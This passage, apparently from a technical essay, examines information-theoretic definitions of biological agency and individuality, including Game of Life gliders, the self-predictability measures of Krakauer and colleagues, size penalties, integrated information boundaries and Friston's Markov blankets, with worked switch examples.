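# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. The pattern moves across cells that stay in place. Of the five cells that were live at the start, only one is live at step 4, and none is live at step 8.

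The measures so far all compare a system's state at one moment with its state at the next, so they require the system to consist of the same variables at both moments. This is true of a switch or a network, but the cells that make up a glider change as it moves.

### A fixed patch and a moving frame

Suppose the grid is 20 cells wide and 20 high, with edges that wrap round, and contains a single glider. The glider returns to its starting point after 80 steps, and the ensemble consists of the 80 moments in that cycle, each equally likely. An observer unfamiliar with gliders might choose a fixed patch of 4 × 4 cells as the system, such as the one in the diagram.

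The patch contains live cells at only 19 of the 80 steps. Its state has an entropy of 1.77 bits, and knowing its present state leaves only 0.21 bits of uncertainty about its next state. A patch with no live cells usually stays that way, and a patch containing most of a glider shows where the glider is going. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about when the glider will arrive.

Now suppose the patch is a frame that jumps one cell diagonally every four steps to follow the glider. It always contains a whole glider in one of four phases, and each phase leads to the next. Every cell outside the frame is dead.

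| System | $A^*$ | $nC$ | Heteronomy | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 1.57 | 0.21 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Moving frame | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The score of 1.57 bits is for a fixed patch of the grid rather than for the glider, and all 20 such patches along the glider's path get the same score. On an endless grid, the glider would leave the patch and never return. The patch would then be dead by the definition in *ACI#6*, although the glider would still be travelling.

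The moving frame gives a much better result, with full closure and the maximum score for four phases. According to *Biological arrow of time* (2024), researchers who study cellular automata as computers regard gliders as transferring information and oscillators, which repeat in place, as storing it. In the moving frame, the glider is an oscillator, so it would count as storing information instead of transferring it.

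But the observer had to find the glider before making a frame follow it. Searching every frame that moves at a constant speed would also find a lone glider, since most of those frames would contain nothing. A crab doesn't move at a constant speed, though, and searching every possible path would amount to looking for the crab itself.

Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, avoided a moving frame by grouping cells at different times into larger units. He took two squares that a glider could travel between, $n$ diagonal cells apart and $4n$ steps apart in time. As the distance grew, the number of inputs that could be distinguished by their effect on the later square fell to five, and four of those were the glider's phases. So gliders can show up in an analysis that makes no reference to them, although the squares had to lie along a glider's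 path.

Bertschinger and his co-authors in the Leipzig group had early doubts about the division between system and environment. To explore these doubts, they evaluated the measure in *Autonomy* on gliders and on an automaton that Varela, Maturana and Uribe had published in 1974. That automaton illustrates autopoiesis, or self-production, Maturana and Varela's term for a system whose processes keep regenerating its own parts and boundary. In the automaton, a catalyst turns simple particles into segments, which bond into a chain and later decay. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) describes how these rules alone can produce a distinction between an inside, near the catalyst, and an outside.

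The membrane raises the same problem as the glider, but with particles in place of cells. The membrane repairs itself as its segments decay and drift away, so an observer who follows a fixed list of segments will end up tracking loose particles. An observer who watches a fixed region will lose the membrane if it moves.

### What an account of agents has to allow

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016), turned this difficulty into three requirements. They imagine a model of the whole biosphere that is accurate enough for living things to appear in it. Someone who wants to pick those living things out of the model must cope with the following:

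- Metabolism: a bacterium's particles at one time are not its particles later, so following a set of particles loses the bacterium.
- Motility: an organism doesn't stay in one region, so following a region loses it too.
- Counterfactual variation: if the continents had been slightly different, there could still have been bacteria, but in other places and made of other matter. An animal might also have turned left instead of right.

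Biehl and colleagues credit the 2014 preprint by Krakauer and colleagues with handling metabolism and motility, because its method selects the agent's variables separately at each time step. The method still fails the last requirement, because it selects them using mutual information, which averages over all possible histories. The agent's variables can therefore change from one time step to the next but not from one history to another.

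For example, suppose a glider starts in the top half of a grid in half of all runs and in the bottom half in the rest. The preprint's method requires the same set of cells to count as the agent at step 40 in every run. A set that covers both possible locations is half empty space in any given run, while a set that covers only one misses the glider in half of the runs.

Biehl argues in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* that no rule can determine the glider's state from each grid alone. A grid can contain a glider and, a little further along the same path, a pattern identical to what that glider will become 17 steps later. A rule that must recognise the glider at every stage of its journey would find two stages in this grid and couldn't give a single answer, because telling the two patterns apart requires the grid's history.

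### Integrated spatiotemporal patterns

Biehl and colleagues therefore drop the idea that an agent is a set of variables. Their basic object is a spatiotemporal pattern, which is a set of particular values at particular places and times. "This cell is live at step 1 and that cell is live at step 2" is such a pattern. Every history contains an enormous number of patterns, most of no interest, so the problem is choosing among them.

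To choose, they ask whether the parts of a pattern occur together more often than they would if they were independent. For a pattern $x_O$ and a way $\pi$ of dividing it into parts $x_b$, the evidence for integration is

$$\text{mi}_\pi(x_O) = \log_2\frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b\in\pi} p(x_b)}$$

or zero if the pattern never occurs. A pattern is integrated if this number is positive for *every* way of dividing it, a requirement that resembles the comparison of cuts in $\Phi$.

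This quantity is closely related to self-predictability. For the keeper switch, the pattern "1, then 1" has probability 0.45 and each of its parts has probability 0.5, so the evidence is $\log_2(0.45/0.25) = 0.85$ bits. The pattern "1, then 0" gets −2.32 bits. The average over all two-step patterns, weighted by how often they occur, is 0.531 bits, which is the keeper's $A^*$. Biehl and colleagues don't take this average, so their method can give different answers for different histories.

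A ring of eight lamps shows how the measure follows a moving object. One lamp, chosen at random, is lit at the start, and the light moves one place clockwise at every step.

| Pattern | Probability | Product of the parts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp 3 lit, then lamp 4 lit | 1/8 | 1/64 | 3 bits |
| Lamp 3 lit, then lamp 3 lit | 0 | 1/64 | 0 |
| Lamp 3 lit, then lamp 7 dark | 1/8 | 7/64 | 0.19 bits |

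The pattern that follows the light is integrated, unlike the one that stays at lamp 3. In a run where the light starts at lamp 6, the integrated pattern also starts there. This meets all three requirements, and nobody had to choose a boundary or move a frame by hand.

The drawback, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that a lit lamp and a dark lamp on the other side of the ring also form an integrated pattern, because a light in one place makes darkness elsewhere slightly more likely. If we follow the light for ten steps, any two or more of its ten positions also form an integrated pattern, even with gaps between them. That makes 1,013 patterns from one light, before counting any dark lamps.

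The method doesn't favour movement either. If the light stayed at whichever lamp it started on, "lamp 3 lit, then lamp 3 lit" would get the same 3 bits. A block, the 2 × 2 square of live cells that never changes in the Game of Life, therefore qualifies as well as a glider does. Biehl and colleagues intend this, because they plan to find persistent objects first, including rocks and crystals, and then check which of them perceive, act and pursue goals.

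They also expect living things to be more integrated in space than rocks, because half a rock is still a rock, while half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one. This is plausible for bacteria, but it wouldn't distinguish organisms from every non-living object, since half a teapot is also rarer than a whole one.

### The test on a small grid

Biehl and colleagues tried the idea on a Game of Life grid of 4 × 4 cells with edges that wrap round. All starting states were equally likely, and they looked only at steps 8, 9 and 10. Of the possible ways to divide a pattern, they checked only the finest, which separates every cell at every step. A positive result on this check is necessary for integration but not sufficient.

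The highest-scoring histories, which contained activity, scored 81.9 and 85.4, while the completely dead grid scored 4.9. The dead grid still passes the test, presumably because it stays dead.

They then took a history with a moving pattern and searched for the best choice of 14 cells at each step. The best choice scored 54.4 and the worst 32.5, and the cells in the best choice changed as the pattern moved. When they shifted the starting state down by one cell, the original choice scored 39.8, while a shifted choice scored 54.4 again.

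These results are weak evidence that the method can handle motility and counterfactual variation, though Biehl and colleagues take them as signs that it can. Choosing 14 cells out of 16 hardly separates an object from its surroundings. The recovery to 54.4 was also certain in advance, because shifting everything on a grid that wraps around changes only the labels. The researchers had hoped to find familiar patterns such as the blinker, a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, and they call the results inconclusive for tracking the structures that matter for agents.

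Larger grids would be a fairer test, but the number of possible states grows quickly, from 65,536 for a 4 × 4 grid to about 69 billion for a 6 × 6 grid.

### Actions and perceptions without a fixed body

If an agent is a pattern in a history, the pattern already includes everything the agent did, and the rules of the grid determine what happens next. Biehl and Polani ask what "acting" could mean in such a world in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017). They start with a set of patterns that a separate criterion must first identify as entities, then compare what happened with what could have happened.

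An entity acts at a given moment if another possible history contains an entity in the same cells, with the same surroundings, that looks different one step later. No one could then have predicted from the surroundings which of the two futures would follow. A perception is a group of possible surroundings that all have the same effect on the next step of entities with the same past.

For example, a single live cell has two perceptions. Its eight neighbours can be arranged in 256 ways, but its next state depends only on whether two or three of them are live. One perception consists of the 84 arrangements that meet this condition, and the other consists of the remaining 172. This kind of grouping generalises the approach in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014), which separated the disturbances that destroy a glider from those it survives, and mapped how the glider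 reacts to the ones it survives.

For an ordinary system with fixed variables, Biehl and Polani prove that actions are possible exactly when $H(S_{t+1}\mid E_t)$ is above zero, meaning that the environment's present state doesn't fully determine the system's next state. The Leipzig group had used the same quantity to express that a system isn't under outside control. By this definition, the keeper acts, but the follower switch never does because it always copies its environment.

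But the definition is broad. Suppose a round rock and a jagged rock could lie in the same spot in otherwise identical fields. Each will have the same shape tomorrow as it has today, so each acts by keeping its shape. A lone glider acts at every step because it could have been in a different phase. A switch that takes random values also acts, and Biehl and Polani accept that this is counterintuitive. They rely on the choice of entities, or on an account of goal-directedness that they don't yet have, to exclude such cases.

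The surplus of integrated patterns also makes it harder to define perceptions. Biehl and Polani can define perceptions uniquely only if no two entities in a single history share a past and then differ. The 1,013 patterns in the ring of lamps repeatedly break that condition. One pattern might include the light's positions at steps 1, 2 and 3, and another its positions at steps 1, 2 and 4. They are identical through step 2 and then differ, although both belong to the same light. A researcher would have to discard most of the integrated patterns before asking what the rest perceive.

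### Gliders in every possible neighbourhood

In the preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (revised July 2025), Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands start from patterns that a human has already recognised and ask how far each one determines its own future. They begin with a single cell, whose current state affects its next state only when exactly two of its eight neighbours are live. This is true of 28 of the 256 possible arrangements of neighbours. If all arrangements are equally likely and the cell is live half the time, its self-predictability is 0.011 bits. A glider in empty space consists entirely of such cells, yet it is perfectly predictable.

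They then took ten small patterns, including a block, a blinker and two phases of the glider, and gave each a border of dead cells. For each pattern, they tried every possible arrangement of the cells around that border, between about 1 million and 17 million in all, and recorded which of the ten patterns, if any, appeared one step later.

From these counts they calculated two entropies. The pattern's entropy is the uncertainty about what it will turn into. The environment's entropy reflects how much the outcome could have varied if another pattern had been in the same surroundings. Their ideal is a pattern with low entropy, which reliably leads to one successor, in an environment with high entropy, where the surroundings alone don't determine the outcome.

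The glider persists less often than the stationary block. Its two phases have pattern entropies of 1.95 and 1.27 bits, but the environment's entropies for continuing as a glider are only 0.01 and 0.07 bits. One phase led to the other in only 2% of cases, and the reverse step almost never happened, while a block remained a block in 23% of cases. These surroundings are harsh, because on average half the cells just outside the dead border are live.

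Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands say that the step from an L-shaped pattern to a blinker is the only one in which the pattern's influence outweighs the environment's, but their printed figures don't support this. In their ideal case, the environment's entropy is higher than the pattern's, but for this step the environment's is 1.35 bits and the pattern's is 1.54. The environment's entropy is higher in six other steps. In one of those, a glider phase turns into something that isn't a glider, so by their criterion the glider would be determining itself in a step where it ceases to exist.

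They conclude more cautiously that self-determination is necessary for agency but not sufficient. They also see a conflict between self-determination and agency, because a system that always turned into the same successor could not make decisions.

### What would separate a glider from a block

In principle, integrated patterns solve the problem that fixed variables created. But they replace the difficulty of drawing a boundary with that of choosing among a vast number of patterns. Integration alone is not a sufficient criterion for that choice, because blocks, fragments of gliders and patches of dead cells also meet it.

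Requiring an agent to produce itself would rule out the fragments but perhaps not the blocks. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that blocks, blinkers and gliders all satisfy Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis. Under the game's rules, a block's live cells keep one another alive, so the block does qualify, but this makes autopoiesis a weak test of agency in the Game of Life.

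A viability limit could also help by removing one of the observer's choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert left the choice of viability function to the scientist, but Beer and colleagues show how to derive the limit for a glider from the network of processes that keeps it going. The glider's own organisation then determines when it has ceased to exist. However, a block has a limit of the same kind.

A more demanding test would be whether a pattern uses information about its surroundings. A glider keeps moving in the same direction whatever lies ahead, and can react only once something is close enough to change its cells. In a grid scattered with blocks, the gliders that lasted a long time would tend to be those with clear paths, and swapping them between grids would destroy some of them. But like the salt boulders in the desert, the gliders would have done nothing to bring about this match with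 their surroundings.

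## An ant colony, a virus and an organism: a score that grows with the system

The parts of an ant colony are easy to see, but it is unclear how many of them make up one individual. The candidates include a single ant, the colony, and the colony together with its nest. Krakauer and colleagues want a theory that can count several of these as individuals at once.

An ant colony can consist of groups of ants that don't touch one another, yet it adapts as a unit because a few members reproduce while the rest work. A virus encodes only a small fraction of the proteins needed to build another virus, so the active parasite inside a cell consists largely of things the host made. A human body contains about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, and some biologists now treat the host and its microbes as one unit, called a holobiont.

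The theory treats individuality as a matter of degree, which helps with cases like the virus. Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?* quotes the physical biologist Chris Kempes, who thinks the useful question about a virus is how much individuality it has. A scattered ant colony fits poorly with the more traditional picture in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, which describes biological individuals as material things with spatial boundaries and contrasts them with processes such as photosynthesis.

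### Three forms of individuality

Krakauer and colleagues name three forms of individuality after three of the measures. Some of the examples below come from their paper and others from the Quanta article.

| Form | Measure | Intended examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal | $A^* = I(S_t;S_{t+1})$ | Humans, other mammals, birds |
| Colonial | $A = I(S_t;S_{t+1}\mid E_t)$ | Microbes, ant colonies, spiderwebs |
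| Environmentally driven | $nC = I(E_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t)$ | Vortices in a heated fluid, tornadoes |

The environmentally driven form covers things that would collapse without outside support, as a tornado does when the temperature or moisture changes. Krakauer told Quanta that the first life on Earth was probably like this.

The measure meant for the vortex doesn't describe it very well. Suppose half the dishes in a laboratory are always heated from below and contain a vortex, while the other half are never heated and contain none. A dish's present state then predicts its next state perfectly, and knowing about the heater adds nothing. $A^*$ is 1 bit and $nC$ is 0, so the vortex looks like an organism. If the heaters instead switch on and off at random, and a vortex appears or vanishes one step later, $A^*$ is 0 and $nC$ is 1 bit. Yet the vortices need heat equally in both laboratories. Transfer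 entropy measures only how much knowing the environment improves a prediction made from the system's present state, so it is zero when the environment's support never changes.

An ant colony's score can also leave out the effects of its own work. Ants lay scent trails that guide other ants later. If the observer counts the trails as environment, the colonial measure subtracts whatever the trails predict about the colony, much as it gave the controller switch a lower score because the switch influenced its surroundings.

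### Why a larger system never scores lower

Suppose an observer moves a part of the environment, $D$, into the system, leaving $E'$ as the new environment. By the chain rule, the enlarged system's self-predictability is

$$I(S_t,D_t;S_{t+1},D_{t+1}) = I(S_t;S_{t+1}) + I(S_t;D_{t+1}\mid S_{t+1}) + I(D_t;S_{t+1},D_{t+1}\mid S_t)$$

The first term on the right is the old score. The other two are conditional mutual information, which is never negative, so the new score can't be lower than the old one. The same steps work for the colonial measure:

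$$I(S_t,D_t;S_{t+1},D_{t+1}\mid E'_t) = I(S_t;S_{t+1}\mid D_t,E'_t) + I(S_t;D_{t+1}\mid S_{t+1},D_t,E'_t) + I(D_t;S_{t+1},D_{t+1}\mid E'_t)$$

The old environment consisted of $D$ and $E'$, so, as before, the first term on the right is the old score and the other two can't be negative.

The derivation doesn't require $D$ to have any connection with the system. Two unrelated keeper switches score 0.531 bits each and 1.062 bits together. If each ant in an ensemble is paired with a distant pebble that has one of eight equally common shapes, adding the pebble raises the score by 3 bits. A pebble with the same shape in every case would leave the score unchanged. The whole world always has the highest possible score, though something smaller sometimes ties with it.

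This also complicates the idea that individuality comes in degrees. A colony must score at least as high as any ant in it, however badly organised it is, and so must a collection of ants in separate jars. The raw score therefore can't show whether a colony is more of an individual than its members.

In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that their quantities "suggest a natural procedure for identifying the boundaries of the individual". In the 2020 paper, they derive the result above and concede that $A^*$ and $A$ are "not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals". They say that precise boundaries would require a penalty on system size, and that they aimed to offer several informational "windows" on individuality, not to find the best partition.

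Transfer entropy behaves differently. When $D$ joins the system, it becomes

$$nC' = nC - I(D_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t) + I(E'_t;D_{t+1}\mid S_t,D_t,S_{t+1})$$

The subtracted term is information that used to enter from outside and now flows within the system. The added term is information that $D$ receives from what remains outside. Either term can be larger, as a world of three switches shows. The first switch is a keeper, the second is a follower that copies the third, and the third keeps its own value with probability 0.9.

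| System | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| The keeper and the follower | 1.062 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| All three switches | 1.531 | 1.531 | 0 |

Transfer entropy rises when the follower joins the system and falls when the switch it copies joins too. It must fall to zero once the system includes the whole world, because there is then no environment to receive information from. An observer who looks for the lowest transfer entropy can therefore always choose the whole world, and in this example could also choose the keeper alone.

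### Stopping where the gain levels off

Krakauer and colleagues suggest enlarging the system one variable at a time. If a new variable does not increase the information, the observer has needlessly included part of the environment.

An observer following this rule would never stop adding unrelated keepers to the system, because each new one adds 0.531 bits. The rule also leaves out real parts of a system if they are redundant. If two cells in a body always have the same state, the second adds no bits once the first is included, although it belongs to the body just as much.

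They also describe a stricter sign of progress, in which individuality rises while environmental determination falls. This handles the two keepers correctly, since their transfer entropy is already zero and can't fall. It would also keep a pebble separate from an ant, provided observing the pebble didn't help predict what the ant would do next.

But the stricter rule tends to count whatever drives a system as part of it. The tree from the first section had a self-predictability of 0.35 bits and a transfer entropy of 0.65 bits. If the observer adds the calendar month to the system, self-predictability rises to 3.58 bits and transfer entropy drops to zero, so the rule counts the seasons as part of the tree. It would also count a host cell as part of the virus inside it. That may be reasonable while the virus is active, but the virus also leaves that cell and infects others.

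### Charging for size

The penalty that Krakauer and colleagues call for could be a fixed $c$ bits per variable. One keeper then scores $0.531 - c$ and two score $1.062 - 2c$. If $c$ is below 0.531, each additional keeper raises the score, so the system keeps growing. If $c$ is above 0.531, even the first keeper lowers the score, so the best system is empty. No fixed penalty picks out one keeper as an individual and leaves the other outside.

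A penalty that rises with size can stop the observer from adding unrelated switches. If the penalty for a system of $n$ switches is $0.2n^2$ bits, one keeper scores 0.331 and two score 0.262, so the observer stops at one. But if the penalty is $0.1n^2$ bits, the best system contains three unrelated keepers, so the number of switches that count as one individual depends on the penalty the observer chooses.

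The penalty for including variables also depends on how the observer counts them. Suppose it is 2 bits per variable. The pebble's shape adds 3 bits, so it is worth including as a single variable with eight values, but not as three yes-or-no variables, which carry a total penalty of 6 bits.

Libby, Grochow and colleagues (2016), in *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen*, use a less arbitrary penalty. They treat organisms as a simplified description of a detailed biological model, and score that description on both the accuracy of its predictions and the effort of measuring and computing. A lichen is a partnership between fungi and algae, so either the lichen or its partners could reasonably count as the organisms. In their model, the best units were complex mixtures of many entities that don't resemble organisms in the usual sense. This could be a discovery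 about lichens, or it could equally mean that a convenient unit for prediction need not be an organism.

Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, builds on this approach. Three cells heading at 240, 220 and 200 degrees can be summarised as one body heading at 220, with no cell more than 20 degrees off. For cells heading at 350, 240 and 80 degrees, the average is off by up to 143 degrees. Bourrat would treat a group as an individual if one can predict its future nearly as well from the summary as from its cells.

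A computer limited to 100 operations can follow ten cells for ten steps, or two groups of those cells for fifty. With 500 operations, it could follow all ten cells for fifty steps and would no longer need the groups. Bourrat accepts that individuals are in this sense tools of description, but argues that limits on measurement and computing often make them indispensable, so biologists are right to treat them as if they were real. This explains well why biologists talk about organisms, but it is less satisfying as an account of where an organism ends, since that shouldn't depend on how much computing power an observer has.

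Bourrat also warns that a shared environment can make separate cells look like one individual, as when cells near the same patch of food all head towards it. To detect such cases, he suggests checking whether the same grouping also works for other traits, such as the cells' response to light, and whether it works in each state of the environment.

### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

Another way to correct for a system's size is to divide the score by the number of variables. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, did this in a computer model of evolution called Tangled Nature. Each of 1,024 possible species helps or harms some of the others, and these effects determine how likely a species' members are to reproduce. Mutant offspring belong to a different species. The ecosystem settles into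 long stable periods, broken by upheavals in which one set of species replaces another.

They ran 10,000 simulations at each mutation rate and calculated $A^*$ per species for groups of up to 15 species. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. The highest-scoring group size was five or six up to a mutation rate of 0.03, and three at 0.04. At 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations formed.

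Rajpal and colleagues interpret the groups as units on which selection can act. In a control where every species affected every other equally, groups larger than two showed no advantage, which supports the role of interactions. But the ensemble consists of many runs at the same generation, so lasting differences between runs raise the score, as lasting differences in shape did for the rocks. A group may therefore score well because it keeps itself going, or only because its populations differ from run to run and stay different.

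They also describe an informational individual as a subsystem that predicts its own future better than any of its parts, and that becomes less predictable if anything is added to it. They attribute this definition to Krakauer and colleagues. $A^*$ can't meet the second condition because it never falls as the system grows, but the division by size allows a peak.

Dividing the score by the system's size works well for a pair of switches that copy each other with probability 0.9. Together they score 0.531 bits per switch, while either one alone scores zero, so the observer correctly prefers the pair. But if the observer adds the unrelated pebble, the average rises to 1.35 bits. Dividing by size raises the score whenever the observer adds something that scores above the current average, even if it is unrelated to the rest of the system.

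### Comparing the whole with its parts

An observer can avoid rewarding unrelated additions by subtracting what the parts predict about themselves separately:

$$I(X_t;X_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X_{i,t};X_{i,t+1})$$

where $X$ is the whole system and the $X_i$ are its parts. For two unrelated keepers this is $1.062 - 1.062 = 0$. For the pair that copy each other it is 1.062, because neither switch predicts its own next value. Rajpal and colleagues use this difference to study how closely a species and its environment evolve together, and point out that it can become negative when the parts are highly correlated. Two keepers that always flip at the same moment, for example, score $0.531 - 1.062 = -0.531$. The version they prefer adds a correction for shared information, which brings this pair up to zero, but that is still no better than two unrelated switches.

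Two separate pairs of switches, in which each switch copies its partner, pose a subtler problem. If the parts are the four switches, the two pairs together score 2.124 bits, twice as much as either pair. This is the unrelated-pebble problem again, with a second ant in place of the pebble. The remedy, roughly as in integrated information ($\Phi$), is to score a system by the information lost at the cut that loses the least. Cutting between the pairs loses nothing, so the four switches together score zero, while each pair still scores 1.062 bits. The score can now fall as the system grows, so it can peak, and the peak can mark a boundary.

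### A boundary that widens and narrows

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia used $\Phi$ to look for an agent's boundary, which they argue correlations alone can't reveal directly. Their model has three binary units, with the environment influencing the sensor, the sensor influencing the motor, and the motor influencing the environment. They also connected the motor back to the sensor and varied the strength of that connection from 0 to 3.

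Only the sensor-motor pair and the full set of three units had a $\Phi$ above zero. The full set had the higher $\Phi$ when the extra connection was weak, and the pair did when it was strong, because the motor's signal then drowned out the environment's, which had almost no effect on the pair. At a strength of about 1.1, which of the two had the higher $\Phi$ depended on the units' current state, so the boundary included the environment at some moments and excluded it at others. A boundary based on self-predictability would have included all three units at every strength.

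Aguilera and colleagues propose this movement as a signature of agency. If $\Delta\Phi$ is the sensor-motor pair's $\Phi$ minus that of all three units, and angle brackets denote an average over time, their measure is

$$\langle|\Delta\Phi|\rangle - |\langle\Delta\Phi\rangle|$$

This is zero if the same combination always has the higher $\Phi$, and positive if the lead changes.

They then evolved agents with the same basic structure to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, while the light occasionally moved. At most strengths of the connections between agent and environment, most of the 20 best agents scored zero on the new measure. The exception was a strength of about 1, where they suspect the task was possible but not yet easy. So an agent generally didn't need a moving boundary to do as well as the others.

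The idea of a moving boundary suits a virus, which is almost inert outside a cell and closely involved with its host inside one, and a person who picks up a tool and puts it down. But the measure shows only that the boundary moves, and in this model random changes in the units' states could cause the movement. Calling it control, as Aguilera and colleagues do, requires evidence that the agent's own activity causes the shifts. The candidate boundary also follows from the wiring, since the sensor and motor are the only units that directly influence each other in both directions.

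Aguilera and colleagues place the boundary around the combination with the highest $\Phi$. This would also force a choice between nested individuals, such as an ant and its colony. An observer who wants to count both as individuals would have to keep every combination that has a higher $\Phi$ than its close alternatives.

### Separating individuals by intervention

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, distinguishes unrelated things by disturbing them. In cellular automata, the method looks for later regions of the grid from which an observer could work out what change someone had made to an earlier region. Two identical objects count as separate individuals if disturbing either one doesn't affect the other. By this standard the two keepers are separate, because flipping one never affects the other.

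Intervention alone doesn't limit size, since a large enough region contains the effects of every disturbance. Doubrovinski notes that without some constraint the whole grid would trivially be one individual, and so requires the later region to be connected, easy to specify, and close to the smallest size that preserves the disturbance. The observer chooses how close, which brings back a penalty on size in another form. An advantage is that the observer can vary the thresholds and see which individuals are still identified over a wide range.

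The main example is a rule under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. A square pattern with sides of $q$ cells splits into four separate individuals within $q$ steps. But the rule copies every pattern in the same way, so an additional test meant to find the natural scale of an individual can't rank one square above another of the same size.

### Searching for individuals in real data

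Krakauer and colleagues give no algorithm for finding the best boundary. As Bourrat points out, $n$ variables allow $2^n - 2$ ways of assigning some to the system and the rest to the environment. With 100 variables, that is more than $10^{30}$. Bourrat suggests considering only groups of neighbouring cells as a first approximation for simple organisms. For an ant colony, a similar shortcut would exclude a distant pebble but not one in the nest, and it might also exclude an ant out looking for food.

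The method also needs a lot of data. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) credits it with being able to look for individuals without assuming that they replicate, but notes that it requires joint probabilities for the system and its environment over time. An observer would have to estimate these from repeated observations or a long enough record. Even ten yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible combinations of present and next states.

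Rajpal and colleagues expect better ecological data to make real applications possible, but say their methods need more work first. In the Quanta article, the palaeontologist Jennifer Hoyal Cuthill applies the theory's ideas to rangeomorphs, fern-shaped animals that lived on the sea floor more than half a billion years ago. Researchers once thought they were colonies, like modern sea pens, and later proposed that a single animal could have grown into the same shape. Hoyal Cuthill treats the branching body as a record of its growth, which nutrients in the water partly shaped, and sees signs of both organismal individuality and environmental determination. This is an interpretation of the fossils, and the article reports no calculated scores.

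Maxwell Ramstead, a researcher at McGill University when Quanta interviewed him, accepts the use of information theory but thinks the definition is too general. He wants one that separates organisms from hurricanes, and suggests that it should include how an organism maintains its own boundary. He also doubts that an organism could use the quantities in the theory to keep itself alive. An observer can compare an ant's states over thousands of moments, but the ant has to survive using only what it senses inside and outside its body.

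## A living cell: the boundary as a statistical screen

Ramstead also works on a rival approach that starts with the boundary between a system's inside and outside, whereas self-predictability concerns persistence through time. The standard example is a living cell. Nearly everything in the fluid around a cell affects its interior only through the membrane, so an observer who knew the membrane's full state would learn little more about the interior by examining the fluid.

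### Screening off the outside

A Markov blanket is an exact version of such a screen. It is a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside statistically independent of the outside:

$$I(\text{inside};\text{outside}\mid\text{blanket}) = 0$$

Suppose three switches form a chain. The outside switch is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the middle switch copies it with probability 0.9, and the inside switch copies the middle one with probability 0.9. The inside and outside switches then share 0.320 bits of mutual information. But the middle switch is a Markov blanket, because once you know its value, also knowing the outside switch's value doesn't help you predict the inside one.

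A variable that lies between two others doesn't always screen them off from each other. In the earlier example of two tossed coins, reading the record of whether they match makes the coins statistically dependent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "Markov blanket", accounted for this in his definition. In his networks, which have no loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

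In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston based a theory of life on the blanket. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside can affect directly, and active states, which the inside can affect directly.

| Part | What can influence it directly | In a cell |
|---|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states | The surrounding fluid |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states | The surface of the membrane |
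| Active | Sensory, active and internal states | Protein filaments under the membrane |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states | The rest of the interior |

The external and internal states can influence each other only indirectly. The fluid affects the interior through the membrane's surface, and the interior affects the fluid by moving the filaments, which change the cell's shape.

Separation and persistence can occur without each other. If all three switches in the chain take new values at every moment, unrelated to their earlier ones, the middle switch is still a blanket, but the inside switch has no self-predictability. Suppose instead that the inside and outside switches stay at the same value forever, 0 in half of all runs and 1 in the rest, while the middle switch is random. The inside switch then has 1 bit of self-predictability but no blanket, because the middle switch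 doesn't account for the information that the inside and outside switches share.

A blanket also lets information enter, provided it comes through the sensory states, so a system can respond to its surroundings without losing its boundary. This is an advantage over self-predictability, which fell to zero for the crab that always found its food.

### Why a persisting thing would appear to model its world

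Under Friston's free energy principle, anything that lasts must have a Markov blanket and will look as if it models its surroundings. In earlier versions of the principle, living things had to minimise a quantity called free energy or cease to exist. Friston reversed the argument in 2013, claiming that anything that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy.

He starts with forces that act only over short distances. Distant things can't influence each other directly, so whatever lies between them forms a blanket. He then assumes the system is ergodic, meaning that in the long run it spends a fixed fraction of its time in each state. On average, such a system drifts towards the states it occupies most often, while circling around them.

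Which states are common depends partly on what is outside, yet the outside has no direct influence on the internal and active states. They nevertheless drift in the right direction, and so "behave as if they know where they are in the space of external states". To explain this, Friston treats the internal states as encoding a belief about the external ones. With $\psi$, $s$, $a$ and $\lambda$ for the external, sensory, active and internal states, and $q$ for the belief, the free energy is

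$$F = -\ln p(s,a,\lambda) + D\left[\,q(\psi\mid\lambda)\;\|\;p(\psi\mid s,a,\lambda)\right]$$

The first term is surprise, which is high when the system is in a state it rarely occupies. The second measures how much the belief differs from the true probabilities of the external states given the blanket and internal states. It is zero only if the two are identical. Friston argues that the internal and active states change in a way that reduces $F$. The internal states then seem to infer what is outside, and the active states seem to keep the system in its usual range, as when a cell regulates its salt concentration.

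Even very simple things can appear to hold beliefs. When the middle switch in the chain is at 1, the inside switch is most likely at 1, and the outside switch has a 90% chance of being at 1. An observer can therefore read a 1 on the inside switch as a 90% belief about the outside one, although the inside switch only copies its neighbour. Friston accepts something similar, calling the resulting self-regulation "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

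### The particle soup

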